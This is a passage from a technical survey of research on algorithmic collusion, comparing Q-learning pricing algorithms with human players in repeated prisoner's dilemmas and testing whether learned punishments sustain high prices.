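Schaefer's rule borrows from evolutionary game theory. In a large population, some players follow grim trigger and the rest always defect. If the share following grim trigger is above p*, it grows, and if it is below p*, it shrinks. One can picture a ball on a hill with its summit at p* and a valley on either side. The basin size gives the position of the summit, and Schaefer compares the depths of the two valleys. The depth on the cooperative side divided by the depth on the other side works out as

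(1 − p*)³(1 + p*) / [p*³(2 − p*)].

In the simulations, cooperation appeared once this ratio exceeded roughly K × ε × δ/(1 − δ). Schaefer estimated K from the same simulations, and it rises with the learning rate, from about 31 at α = 0.01 to about 1,400 at α = 0.1.

Schaefer argues that the two depths contain information that the basin size leaves out. But their ratio depends only on p*, so the improvement must come from the other side of the comparison. The rule amounts to a limit on the basin size that becomes stricter as the algorithms learn faster, explore more or become more patient. (Patience also shrinks the basin itself, so it can still help cooperation overall.)

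In the two-price market with R raised from 0.6 to 0.8, δ = 0.75 and α = ε = 0.05, the rule predicts cooperation if p* is below about 19 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the rule of thumb for people. With S = 0, p* is 5 per cent, so the algorithms should cooperate. If being undercut instead brings a loss of 0.5 (S = −0.5), p* is 24 per cent and they should defect. The grim-trigger threshold is 0.22 in both cases, far below δ.

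The rule sharply separated cooperation from defection only when R and δ were well above the minimum that grim trigger requires. Closer to that minimum, some slow-learning pairs cooperated where the rule predicted defection.

In most cooperative pairs, both players had learned to follow win-stay, lose-shift, to always cooperate, or to alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. Win-stay, lose-shift appeared close to the dividing line, and unconditional cooperation tended to replace it further into the cooperative region. Only win-stay, lose-shift punishes an undercut, so much of this cooperation is not collusion in the strict sense.

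Schaefer also compared the algorithms with people in 24 versions of the game from laboratory experiments, and found a correlation above 0.8 between their cooperation rates. Schaefer matched each experiment with the 100 simulated settings closest to it on the rule's own measure and on the distance from the grim-trigger minimum, so the games were not identical. The correlation therefore shows that people and algorithms respond similarly to these two measures, but not that they behave alike in the same game. Only one experiment could distinguish Schaefer's rule from the one-half rule. Its 20 participants cooperated less than half the time, as Schaefer's rule predicts.

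### Algorithms in the games people played

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, had algorithms play the same games as people. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and three values of R combined with four of δ gave twelve games. The researchers ran new experiments with 240 people, mainly at the University of Düsseldorf, for the four games with the higher values of both R and δ. The human data for the other eight games came from earlier studies.

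The algorithms had a one-period memory and a learning rate of 0.15. In the first set of simulations, their exploration faded to zero after about 20 random visits to each entry in an algorithm's internal table. The researchers trained 1,000 pairs for each game. In a further set, exploration never fell below 5 per cent. The table in this section lists the games from riskiest to safest and gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

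| Basin size p* | δ | R | People | Algorithms, exploration fades | Algorithms, exploration stays at 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.81 | 0.75 | 32 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.72 | 0.50 | 40 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.38 | 0.50 | 48 | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0.75 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 0.90 | 32 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.75 | 48 | 68 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 32 | 52 | 38 | 0 |
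| 0.09 | 0.90 | 40 | 80 | 39 | 3 |
| 0.06 | 0.90 | 48 | 89 | 66 | 84 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 40 | 83 | 55 | 74 |
| 0.03 | 0.95 | 48 | 88 | 60 | 92 |

People and algorithms both cooperated more as the risk fell, but people began to cooperate at much higher risk. With a basin of 0.27, people cooperated 60 per cent of the time and the algorithms almost never did, although grim trigger is comfortably an equilibrium in that game. This agrees with Schaefer's finding that algorithms need a basin well below one half. Kasberger and colleagues point out that people come to the laboratory with a lifetime of practice at cooperating, while the algorithms start with none.

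The last column is the most useful evidence for the noise explanation. Permanent exploration reduced cooperation in the games of intermediate risk, in one case from 38 per cent to almost nothing, but raised it in the three safest games. If the algorithms cooperated only because they had explored too little, permanent exploration should have reduced cooperation in every game. A long period of exploration that eventually faded had a similar effect. With 1,000 random visits to each entry instead of 20, the algorithms cooperated slightly more than people in the two safest games and less than before in most of the others. More noise seems to favour the more robust outcome, which can be cooperation.

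People and algorithms also cooperated in different ways. In the four games with high R and δ, between 83 and 95 per cent of people's estimated strategies were versions of grim trigger or tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The algorithms whose exploration faded hardly ever learned grim trigger, though some learned tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, 64 per cent learned a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two players who follow it alternate between both cooperating and both defecting, which explains why the cooperation rate in that game was only 60 per cent.

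Win-shift, lose-shift is easy to exploit. A player who defects when the other cooperates earns 50 instead of 48, and the other player defects in the next period either way. The cooperation in this pattern is therefore spurious collusion. With exploration of at least 5 per cent, the strategy became less common, and the algorithms more often learned unconditional cooperation and win-stay, lose-shift.

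All of these results depend on the algorithms always facing the same partner. When the researchers rematched them at random within groups of ten, as they had done with people, the win-shift, lose-shift strategy disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. Cooperation stayed below 10 per cent except in the games with δ = 0.95 and R of at least 40.

### Cooperation as a share of time

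A firm in a changing market would want its algorithm to keep exploring, which means the algorithms' strategies never settle permanently. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore hold the learning and exploration rates constant and measure cooperation as the share of time the algorithms spend on cooperative strategies.

With two actions and a one-period memory, there are 16 possible strategies. Earlier work had shown that only three of them can be an equilibrium when both players use the same one:

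| Strategy | After both cooperated | After one defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift differ only in the last column, but with constant exploration this difference decides the outcome. At ε = 0.1, each player departs from its preferred action 5 per cent of the time. After an accidental defection, two grim-trigger players resume cooperation only when both cooperate by accident in the same period, and the chance of that is 1 in 400 per period. Both players therefore cooperate in only 2.5 per cent of periods.

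Two players using win-stay, lose-shift return to cooperation after only one period of mutual defection, and both cooperate in about 82 per cent of periods. Grim trigger was almost absent from Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations and from the trained pairs of Calvano and colleagues.

So the two candidate outcomes are always defect and win-stay, lose-shift. A player abandons a strategy when the order of its two actions' Q-values reverses in some state. This is most likely in the state where the Q-values are closest, because a short run of unusual results is enough to reverse them. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure an equilibrium's stability by the smallest gap between the two Q-values in any state.

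If both players always defect, and we ignore exploration for now, the gap is P − S in every state. A player who cooperates once with a defector loses that amount in the current round and nothing in later rounds, because the other player will defect anyway.

If both players use win-stay, lose-shift, the smallest gap is δ(R − P) − (T − R), which occurs in the two states where they should cooperate. The first term is the discounted loss from one period of punishment, and the second is the immediate gain from undercutting.

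Cooperation should take up most of the time if its gap is the larger one, which means

δ > (T − R + P − S)/(R − P).

Without P − S in the numerator, this would be the ordinary condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium. The additional term measures how much more than that it takes to be harder to dislodge than mutual defection. With exploration included, the boundary becomes

δ > 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(T + R − P − S)]}.

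For T = 1, P = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it gives the following values:

| R | S | Grim trigger is an equilibrium from δ = | Cooperation should dominate above δ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.44 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.22 | 1.51 |

The first row is the original two-price market. Since δ cannot exceed 1, cooperation should never dominate there, however patient the algorithms are. The earlier threshold of 0.8 for win-stay, lose-shift in this market ignores exploration. With ε = 0.1, the strategy is not an equilibrium at any δ, because accidents make both cooperation and the threat of punishment less valuable.

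At R = 0.8 and S = 0, the outcome depends on patience. At δ = 0.75, the smallest gap is 0.22 for win-stay, lose-shift and about 0.11 for always defect, so cooperation should last longer. At δ = 0.4, win-stay, lose-shift is still an equilibrium, but its smallest gap is only 0.03, and a few unusual results can end cooperation.

The last three rows show the effect of S. When S is lower, a player loses more by trying to cooperate with a defector, which strengthens mutual defection. Lowering S has little effect on the stability of win-stay, lose-shift, whose players are seldom undercut. In this market, a loss of about a quarter of the temptation payoff is enough to rule out dominant cooperation, even though the grim-trigger condition is unchanged.

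The boundary is always above zero, so this account predicts that algorithms that ignore the future will compete. It therefore cannot explain high prices where theory rules them out. It concerns which of the outcomes that theory allows is selected. Unlike the analyses of stochastic stability without memory, it includes a collusive equilibrium that can be selected.

### How well the boundary predicts

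Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, δ, α and ε. They fixed T = 1 and S = 0, since any prisoner's dilemma can be rescaled to these values. They varied α and ε from 0.1 to 0.2 and δ from 0.55 to 0.85. For each combination, they simulated ten pairs, each with different starting values, for 200 million periods.

They scored the predictions with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Always predicting defection would score at most 0.5. The boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95 overall, with about 0.9 for predicting whether the pair spent more time on cooperative than uncooperative strategies, and about 0.95 for predicting whether both players defected more than half the time.

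The figure was only 0.6 to 0.7 for whether both players *cooperated* at least half the time. Near and above the boundary, one player often defected while the other cooperated, and the two players took each role about equally often. The formula therefore predicts where mutual defection stops dominating better than it predicts where full cooperation begins.

The Düsseldorf simulations with permanent exploration allow a small independent check. At ε = 0.05, the formula gives a boundary of δ = 0.74 for R = 48 and above 1 for the two lower values of R. It predicts that cooperation dominates in three of the twelve games, those with R = 48 and δ of at least 0.75. The formula is right in ten games, but predicting defection in all twelve would have been right in nine, so the check is only weak evidence for the formula. One of its two errors is large. At R = 40, the formula rules out dominant cooperation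 at any δ, but the algorithms cooperated 74 per cent of the time when δ was 0.95.

That game lies outside the range for which Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula. They left out δ above 0.85 because the Q-values of more patient algorithms fluctuate more, and the shares of time often had not settled after 200 million periods. This restriction is serious because Calvano and colleagues used a δ of 0.95, and a firm that changes its prices daily and discounts profits by 5 per cent a year has a δ of about 0.9999. The formula was also less accurate when α and ε were below 0.1, again because the simulations were too short, even though 200 million periods would last about 1,900 years if prices changed every five minutes.

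The formula is a heuristic. It compares how far the Q-values must move before a player abandons its strategy, but not how strongly they fluctuate, which also differs between equilibria. It does not include the learning rate, although a higher learning rate made cooperation much harder to reach in Schaefer's simulations.

Meylahn and Schäfer proved that if the learning rate α is small enough, the pair keeps returning to every combination of strategies that are each a best response to some strategy, so no outcome is permanent. They conjecture, but did not prove, that the share of time spent in each combination eventually stops depending on the starting values. At δ = 0.75, their proof requires a learning rate below 0.00006 even with the most favourable payoffs, far below the rates of at least 0.1 used in the simulations.

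Finally, the formula covers only games with two actions. With 15 prices, firms can undercut by a little or a lot and punish to different degrees, and there are far too many equilibria to compare in pairs. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, profits fell well before δ was low enough to rule out collusion, as one would expect if collusion has to be robust, not just possible. But exploration in those simulations faded to almost nothing, so constant noise cannot have selected the final outcome, though noise during training may have played a part.

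## Whether the punishments make undercutting unprofitable

Unlike the other explanations, learned punishment implies that undercutting would be unprofitable because the rival would respond, and researchers can check this directly. In the tradition of James Friedman and Dilip Abreu, a punishment scheme must respond to departures from a particular path of prices and make those departures unprofitable. A rival that cuts its price after an undercut meets the first requirement, but whether it meets the second depends on which departures one considers. A firm might undercut once and then return to its usual strategy, or it might undercut and then choose all its later prices to earn as much as possible. The impulse-response test of Calvano and colleagues covers only the first case.

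### A single undercut and the best plan

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Kauê Lopes de Moraes and Rodrigo De Losso tested both. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for two million periods each in the same market, with the same 15 prices and a δ of 0.95, then switched off learning and exploration and examined the finished strategies. The mean collusion index was 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78 and a profit gain of about 87 per cent, so these pairs priced much like the ones from 2020.

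The drop and return appeared again. After a forced one-period undercut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the pairs, and both prices later returned to their earlier levels in 1,006 pairs. These counts answer the objection in *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) that the 2020 results were averages, which could hide many sessions with a different pattern.

Undercutting was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. On average, the undercutting algorithm gained 0.035 in profit in the first period and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards.

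Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then computed each algorithm's best response to its partner's strategy. If that strategy never changes, the partner's next price depends only on the last pair of prices. There are 225 such pairs, so a computer can find the most profitable price after each one. On average, the best response earned 17.5 per cent more discounted profit than the algorithm's own strategy. Only 124 of the 2,048 algorithms were already playing a best response, and both partners were doing so in only one pair of algorithms.

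In this invented example, a single undercut loses money but a longer plan makes money. Suppose each firm earns 0.32 a period at the usual price. A firm that undercuts earns 0.35 once, then 0.25, 0.28 and 0.30 while prices recover. At δ = 0.95, this lowers the firm's discounted profit by 0.09. But suppose the rival's strategy has a flaw, and the rival leaves its price unchanged at one unusual pair of prices where it charges much more than the firm. A firm that knew this could steer prices to that point after the three poor periods and stay there, earning 0.35 in every later period. The extra 0.03 a period is worth 0.49 after discounting, so the whole plan raises the firm's discounted profit by 0.40, or about 6 per cent.

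Checking single departures is enough only if the check covers every state, including those reached after a departure. The trained pairs in the 2020 study almost never passed this stricter check, so their strategies could have had flaws of this kind.

This may also explain why Calvano and colleagues found both algorithms playing a best response in half of their sessions. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the 2020 procedure checks only states on the usual path and assumes that the algorithm returns to its learned strategy after any departure. Small losses in other states can add up. At δ = 0.95, a gain repeated in every period is worth 20 times a one-time gain, so a plan that gained 0.9 per cent of discounted profit at each step would gain about 17.5 per cent overall. In the 2020 study, the average loss across all 225 states was 1.8 per cent.

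On that reading the two studies agree, but some of the sessions counted as equilibria in 2020 may not be equilibria. The reading could be wrong, because Calvano and colleagues describe their procedure as finding best responses and conclude that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit the trained algorithms. If their procedure accounted for the best continuation, the two studies contradict each other.

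Differences in training explain part of the gap. The 2026 study restarted play from random prices every 10,000 periods and stopped after a fixed time, whereas the original sessions ran until the strategies settled. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs under the original rule. A single undercut was unprofitable in all five, and the best plan gained 10.4 per cent on average. Five pairs are too few to establish the typical gain, but longer training evidently does not always remove it.

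If both firms charge the typical price of 1.78 and the rival never reacts, the best undercut raises a firm's profit by about 10 per cent. To gain 17.5 per cent, a firm has to lead its rival to prices above 1.78. So at least part of that gain comes from poorly learned responses to price pairs that the algorithms rarely visited. A firm could find such a plan only by knowing its rival's strategy or by experimenting a great deal.

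Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the deterrence incomplete because the punishments make a single undercut unprofitable but not the best available plan. They suggest that the two algorithms are in a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player is right about what normally happens but has wrong, untested beliefs about what would happen otherwise.

### Responses to price rises

*On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that price rises set off price wars, just as undercuts do. One might expect a different response to a price rise if the low prices after an undercut are there to deter undercutting. The 2026 study confirmed the finding. When the researchers forced one algorithm up to the monopoly price for a period, its rival cut its price from about 1.78 to about 1.51. This happened in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices then recovered as they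 do after an undercut.

Epivent and Lambin also found that algorithms may settle on outcomes worse than the one-shot Nash equilibrium and punish departures from them. If the punishments served to protect high profits, there would be no reason for them to occur at such outcomes.

In their 2023 reply to critics, Calvano and colleagues point out that grim trigger punishes any departure from the agreed price, including a price rise. Punishing price rises is therefore compatible with genuine collusion, and Epivent and Lambin agree that it can be part of an equilibrium. But Calvano and colleagues find it puzzling that algorithms would learn to do this by trial and error. A firm that raises its price alone loses customers to its rival, so the rival has no obvious reason to start a price war.

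The finding rules out the idea that the algorithms recognise undercutting and respond specifically to it. It does not affect whether undercutting is profitable, which depends only on what the rival does afterwards.

Other algorithms may respond differently. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023, version revised in May 2026), Banerjee trained 100 pairs of deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. The demand formula was the same, and the average price was 1.65, which gives a collusion index of 0.38. When a rival raised its price by 0.16 for five periods, the algorithm had raised its own by 0.10 by the end. When the rival cut its price by the same amount, the algorithm had cut its own by 0.06.

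Banerjee interprets this as punishing cuts and accommodating rises, as theory would suggest. But these algorithms set their price relative to the rival's, for example by matching it or going one step below it, so they are likely to follow it both up and down. Responding to a cut of 0.16 with a cut of 0.06 also looks more like partial matching than punishment.

### What the return to high prices shows

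Once learning and exploration are off, two firms' last prices fully determine their next ones. There are only 225 possible price pairs, so the firms must eventually repeat one, and from then on they either stay at the same prices or repeat the same cycle forever. For 89 per cent of the pairs of firms in the 2026 study, every starting point led to the same outcome. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar figure, 92 per cent, and took it as a sign that the algorithms reliably restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue instead that if every path leads to the same outcome, prices will return there whatever disturbed them, so the return is not evidence of a completed punishment.

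To see how much of this comes from training, they ran the same test on 1,024 pairs with random Q-values:

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of long-run outcomes per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of starting points that lead to the main outcome | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Returns to the earlier prices after a one-period change | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods until the return, where there is one | 5.1 | 14.1 |

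A return to earlier prices is weak evidence of a learned strategy on its own, because even pairs that have learned nothing return 70 per cent of the time. Training makes the return faster and nearly certain.

A single long-run outcome is not evidence against punishment either. In the two-price market, two firms that play win-stay, lose-shift also reach the high price from every starting point, within two periods. Yet at δ = 0.95 their punishment works, because neither firm could gain from any plan to deviate, however long. We therefore cannot tell from a single long-run outcome whether the punishment works or the strategies merely lead back to the same prices.

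den Boer and colleagues show the opposite problem with a pair of strategies that produces the whole drop-and-return pattern without being an equilibrium:

| | After both priced high | After being undercut | After undercutting | After both priced low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | High | High | Low | High |
| Firm B | High | Low | High | High |

Suppose a researcher forces A to undercut. A earns 1, both firms price low in the next period, and both then return to the high price. With the payoffs of the two-price market and δ = 0.95, A earns 1.095 over the first two periods in present value, compared with 1.17 if it had kept its price high, so undercutting is unprofitable for A. But A never responds when B undercuts, so B could undercut in every period and earn 1 instead of 0.6. In this example, forcing B to undercut as well would reveal the missing punishment. With 15 prices, testing every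 one-period undercut by both firms could still miss a profitable longer plan.

A two-price version of the 2020 market has few enough strategies to check them all for equilibrium, and den Boer and colleagues did so. In 1,000 simulations, both algorithms ended up playing win-stay, lose-shift in 41 per cent of pairs, playing grim trigger in 2.4 per cent and always pricing low in 3.6 per cent. The other 53 per cent or so were not in equilibrium. Both firms priced high about 75 per cent of the time, so punishment equilibria account for only part of the high prices.

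Still, 43 per cent is far more than one pair in 1,024. The two-price algorithms have only eight Q-values to learn instead of 3,375, which suggests that many of the 15-price algorithms fall short because they haven't learned enough about unusual states. In the two-price market, 55 per cent of pairs reached one of the two punishment equilibria when exploration faded most slowly, but only 1 per cent did when it faded fastest. If too little exploration caused all the high prices, one would expect the reverse. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) likewise reports that in a simplified market, the most successful algorithms learn win-stay, lose-shift.

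A one-period memory is enough for punishment with 15 prices as well. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishing strategies by hand in a table of the same size. One priced at the Nash level for as long as its rival undercut, then returned to the collusive price. The other punished permanently, using its own last price to track that the punishment had begun. Both worked as intended, so the learned strategies could have taken this form, but they did not.

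The same study compared each algorithm's reaction to its rival's last price with the best reply in the one-shot game, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.18. The low correlation is weak evidence about punishment, which need not resemble a one-shot best reply. For example, a strategy that charged 1.78 after both firms had charged 1.78, and the Nash price otherwise, would have a correlation of about 0.12.

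### Where the low prices come from

Calvano and colleagues base an argument on small undercuts, after which prices fall further before they recover. The comparison with random pairs does not answer this argument, because it counts how often prices return, not how far they fall first. The further fall in trained pairs' prices still needs an explanation.

The low prices may be left over from early training. In the 2020 results, the rival's price just after an undercut hardly depends on where it started. It falls from 1.70 to about 1.53, from 1.78 to about 1.55, and from 1.93 to about 1.57. den Boer and colleagues calculate that in this market the best price against a rival that prices at random is 1.58. Every algorithm begins by facing such a rival, and once exploration fades it seldom revisits unusual price pairs, so its preferred price after such pairs may still be close to what it learned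 at the start. This conjecture would explain why price cuts and rises produce nearly the same response. The low price would still make a single undercut unprofitable, even though the algorithm had not learned it as a punishment.

The nearly constant low price also weakens another argument for punishment, that harsher punishments went with higher profits across the learning settings. Calvano and colleagues measured harshness by the percentage by which the rival cut its price. If prices always fall to about 1.55, that percentage is automatically larger when they start higher: 10 per cent from 1.70 and about 19 per cent from 1.93. Some of the 0.76 correlation between harshness and profits therefore results from how harshness was measured.

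Finer price grids give a similar hint about early training. With two million periods of training throughout, the mean collusion index in the 2026 study fell as the number of prices rose:

| Number of prices | 15 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion index | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain that the same amount of exploration must cover many more price pairs, so the algorithms learn less about how to get back to a high price. With 100 or 200 prices, almost all pairs of algorithms ended at nearly the same price.

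An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of 1.58, which is again the best price against a random rival. With 200 prices, each algorithm has eight million Q-values and only two million periods to revise them, so it may have kept the price its starting values favoured. Calvano and colleagues let their algorithms train until their strategies settled, and still found a profit gain of 70 per cent with 100 prices. The low index on fine grids may therefore reflect unfinished training more than any limit on collusion.

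### Matching trained algorithms with new partners

If a firm has learned a general rule for punishing undercutters, the rule should also work against a new competitor. Calvano and colleagues matched trained algorithms with partners from other sessions, leaving learning on but switching exploration off. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Switching exploration back on restored the profit gain fully.

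In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) also switched learning off, in a similar market with 20 prices. During training, the profit gain had been between 70 and 87 per cent. When the algorithms were paired with new partners, profits fell on average to the one-shot Nash level and stayed there. If the new partner also had different costs, the profit gain fell by an average of 72 per cent. With learning switched back on, the algorithms regained much of the lost profit, but only after many periods.

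Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, in which a program adapts to the circumstances of its training and fails outside them. Two pairs of programs that settled on the same high price could punish the same undercut quite differently.

In the 2026 study, the collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 across 2,000 random pairings with learning off. An index of 0.13 corresponds to a price of about 1.53. If both firms charged that price, their profit gain would be roughly 22 per cent, close to the initial fall in the 2020 study.

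These results show that a trained algorithm does not learn a general method of colluding, but they leave open whether the original pair's punishments worked. Theory allows many collusive equilibria, and a strategy that works with its original partner may fail against a partner from a different equilibrium.

Pairings of algorithms that had settled on the same price did no better, with an index of 0.14. Two algorithms that had each settled on a constant 1.78 with an identical partner will keep charging that price together if they start at it. But the index averages over all 225 starting points, and from most of the others they cannot return to it.

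Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched the algorithms with a grim-trigger player that began by cooperating. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the algorithms undercut this player, which would otherwise have kept cooperating, and so triggered permanent punishment. Under the original stopping rule, four of the five algorithms tested did the same. Against nine scripted opponents, the mean collusion index was 0.16.

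The study concludes that the algorithms have no working model of their opponent. But its test is another form of rematching, with an opponent the algorithm has never met and cannot learn about. If the starting price differs from the algorithm's usual one, the algorithm is off its usual path from the beginning and will respond as it would have with its old partner. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether that partner could deter it from undercutting.

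Collusion can also survive a change of partner when nothing deters undercutting. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained algorithms that saw only their own last price. In markets with higher costs, these algorithms learned to earn high profits and kept earning them with new partners. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, calls a related mechanism self-punishment, because what follows a price cut does not depend on the rival's actions. A rival that has a fixed strategy and sees only its own last price cannot respond to an undercut, so a firm could undercut it in every period and earn more. Under the strict definition, these high prices are spurious collusion, even though they persist with new partners.

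### Protecting a firm that undercuts

If retaliation holds prices up, shielding undercutters from it should bring prices down. Banerjee tested this by adding an order book to the simulated market. Some buyers commit in advance to buy from a seller that offers them a large enough price cut. That seller keeps these customers for a while even if its rival retaliates. The algorithms cannot observe the order book and have the same choices as before.

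Adding the order book made a previously unprofitable undercut profitable. Algorithms trained with the order book ended at prices 6.2 per cent above the one-shot Nash price, compared with 11.8 per cent for those trained without it.

This comes closer to testing the cause of high prices than watching how a rival responds, because it changes how much an undercutter loses to retaliation. But the order book also guarantees customers to a firm that cuts its price. That makes undercutting more attractive even to an algorithm that has learned nothing about retaliation, so several of the rival explanations would also predict lower prices. A cleaner test would reduce the later losses from undercutting without increasing the immediate gain.

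### Which claims each test can settle

| Test | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing a single undercut | Whether the simplest departure pays | Whether a longer plan pays |
| Forcing a price rise | Whether the response is specific to undercutting | Whether undercutting pays |
| Following prices from every starting point | Whether the return depends on what disturbed prices | Whether the disturbance was costly to the firm that caused it |
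| Computing the best plan | Whether each strategy is a best response to the other | Whether a firm could discover that plan |
| Rematching with learning off | Whether a strategy works with other partners | Whether it works with its own |
| Rematching with learning on | How quickly new partners can raise prices again | Whether punishment sustains the new prices |

All of these tests examine strategies after training, so none can fully establish whether an algorithm assigns a low value to undercutting because its rival retaliated or because of when it happened to try the lower price. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to record each change in the Q-value for undercutting during training, along with the rival's prices at the time and afterwards.

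## Whether prices respond to market conditions and memory as theory says

Training new algorithms in a different market can help show why they price high. If learned punishment keeps prices high, changes that weaken punishment should lower them. But most changes to a market, such as lowering δ, also change what the algorithms have to learn. The folk theorem also doesn't require prices to fall when collusion becomes harder but remains possible.

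### More firms

In theory, more firms make collusion harder. With the demand formula that Calvano and colleagues used, grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price from a δ of about 0.4 with two firms, 0.49 with three and 0.56 with four. All three values are far below 0.95, so theory allows the full monopoly profit in each market. The simulated profits nevertheless fell:

| Firms | Profit gain | Entries in each algorithm's table | Random visits per entry |
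|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 3,375 | About 20 |
| 3 | 64% | 50,625 | About 1 |
| 4 | 56% | 759,375 | About 0.05 |

The last column follows from the researchers' formula for how often random exploration reaches an entry. They kept the exploration schedule the same throughout, so with four firms, random exploration reached only about one entry in twenty. The algorithms faced stronger incentives to undercut and had far less experience to learn from.

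To separate the two effects, Calvano and colleagues gave three firms more exploration and a lower learning rate. The profit gain rose from 64 to about 75 per cent, so roughly half of the drop from the two-firm level came from the harder learning problem. The stronger temptation to undercut may explain the other half. But the extra exploration only partly made up for the larger table, so the harder learning problem could explain some of that half too.

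With more exploration, prices rose and more of the sessions ended in equilibrium. If the algorithms had priced high because they had explored too little to discover undercutting, more exploration should have lowered their prices. The result therefore favours learned punishment as the explanation, although the lower learning rate may have contributed. Punishments were also longer and generally harsher with three or four firms than with two, as expected if they have to deter a stronger temptation to undercut.

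Waltman and Kaymak's memoryless algorithms cannot punish rivals, and their tables of learned values do not grow with the number of firms. With two firms, they cut output by 53 per cent of the distance from the one-shot Nash level to the monopoly level, and with six firms by 64 per cent. The usual prediction that collusion weakens as firms are added therefore failed in a setting where neither punishment nor a growing table could have caused that weakening.

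People seem to be more sensitive than algorithms to the number of sellers. In older laboratory experiments, tacit collusion was frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost absent with four or more. But in some newer experiments, groups of three or four people coordinated about as well as the algorithms.

### Unequal costs and closer substitutes

Unequal costs should also make collusion harder, because the efficient firm is harder to deter from undercutting. Calvano and colleagues tested this by keeping one firm's unit cost at 1 and lowering the other's:

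| Efficient firm's cost | Its market share at one-shot Nash prices | Profit gain | Less efficient firm's relative benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 85% | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 59% | 81% | 1.12 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 76% | 1.27 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 71% | 1.44 |

The last column compares the firms' profits after dividing each by that firm's own one-shot Nash profit. At the widest cost gap, the less efficient firm's ratio was 44 per cent higher than the efficient firm's.

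This division helps to explain why the profit gain fell. To maximise joint profit, the firms would have to shift sales to the efficient one. The less efficient firm might then earn less than under competition, and the efficient firm has no way to compensate it. An arrangement that favours the less efficient firm avoids this problem but reduces joint profit. Calvano and colleagues conclude that unequal costs led the algorithms to coordinate on a less profitable outcome, but did not make coordination harder.

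The direction of the change matches theory, but the reason for it does not. If the efficient firm's temptation to undercut were the obstacle, we would expect the surviving arrangements to favour that firm. At δ = 0.95, that temptation may be too weak to matter.

Adding firms changes the size of the table but making their costs unequal does not, so this comparison is cleaner. It also bears on the view that algorithms price high because they learn in step. Firms with costs of 1 and 0.25 earn different profits at the same prices, so their estimates cannot stay equal. In Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, coupling became less common when the players differed only in their starting estimates. A profit gain of 71 per cent therefore suggests that high prices in this market do not depend on the algorithms being nearly identical.

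In theory, closer substitutes can make collusion easier or harder, because punishment can do more damage but a small price cut also wins more customers. In the simulations, the profit gain fell only slightly as the products became more alike, and it was still above 77 per cent when they were identical.

### Demand and competitors that firms cannot foresee

When Calvano and colleagues added random demand to their market, average profits changed little. The algorithms set prices without knowing whether demand would be weak, normal or strong, but they saw each other's prices afterwards, so an undercut was as visible as before. Theory gives hardly any reason for prices to fall in this case, because the usual argument that unpredictable demand hinders collusion assumes that firms cannot see each other's prices.

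Random variation in demand reduced the profit gain from 85 per cent, when demand was constant, to 80 per cent with moderate variation and 70 per cent with larger variation. This is probably because random demand makes profits harder to learn from. With the larger variation, two firms that both charge 1.78 earn between 0.25 and 0.36 each, depending on demand. Undercutting adds at most about 0.03 to a firm's profit when demand is normal, so random changes in demand can easily hide the gain.

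Chance can also hide the losses from punishment, so the result does not clearly favour one explanation of the high prices. It does fit the view that noise makes collusion harder to maintain, even where theory still allows it.

*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) describes a study by the same researchers that properly tested what happens when firms cannot observe their rivals' prices. The 2021 study followed a model by Edward Green and Robert Porter in which firms have to infer undercutting from market outcomes that also depend on chance. The Q-learners still colluded, which the theory permits as long as chance does not obscure undercutting too much.

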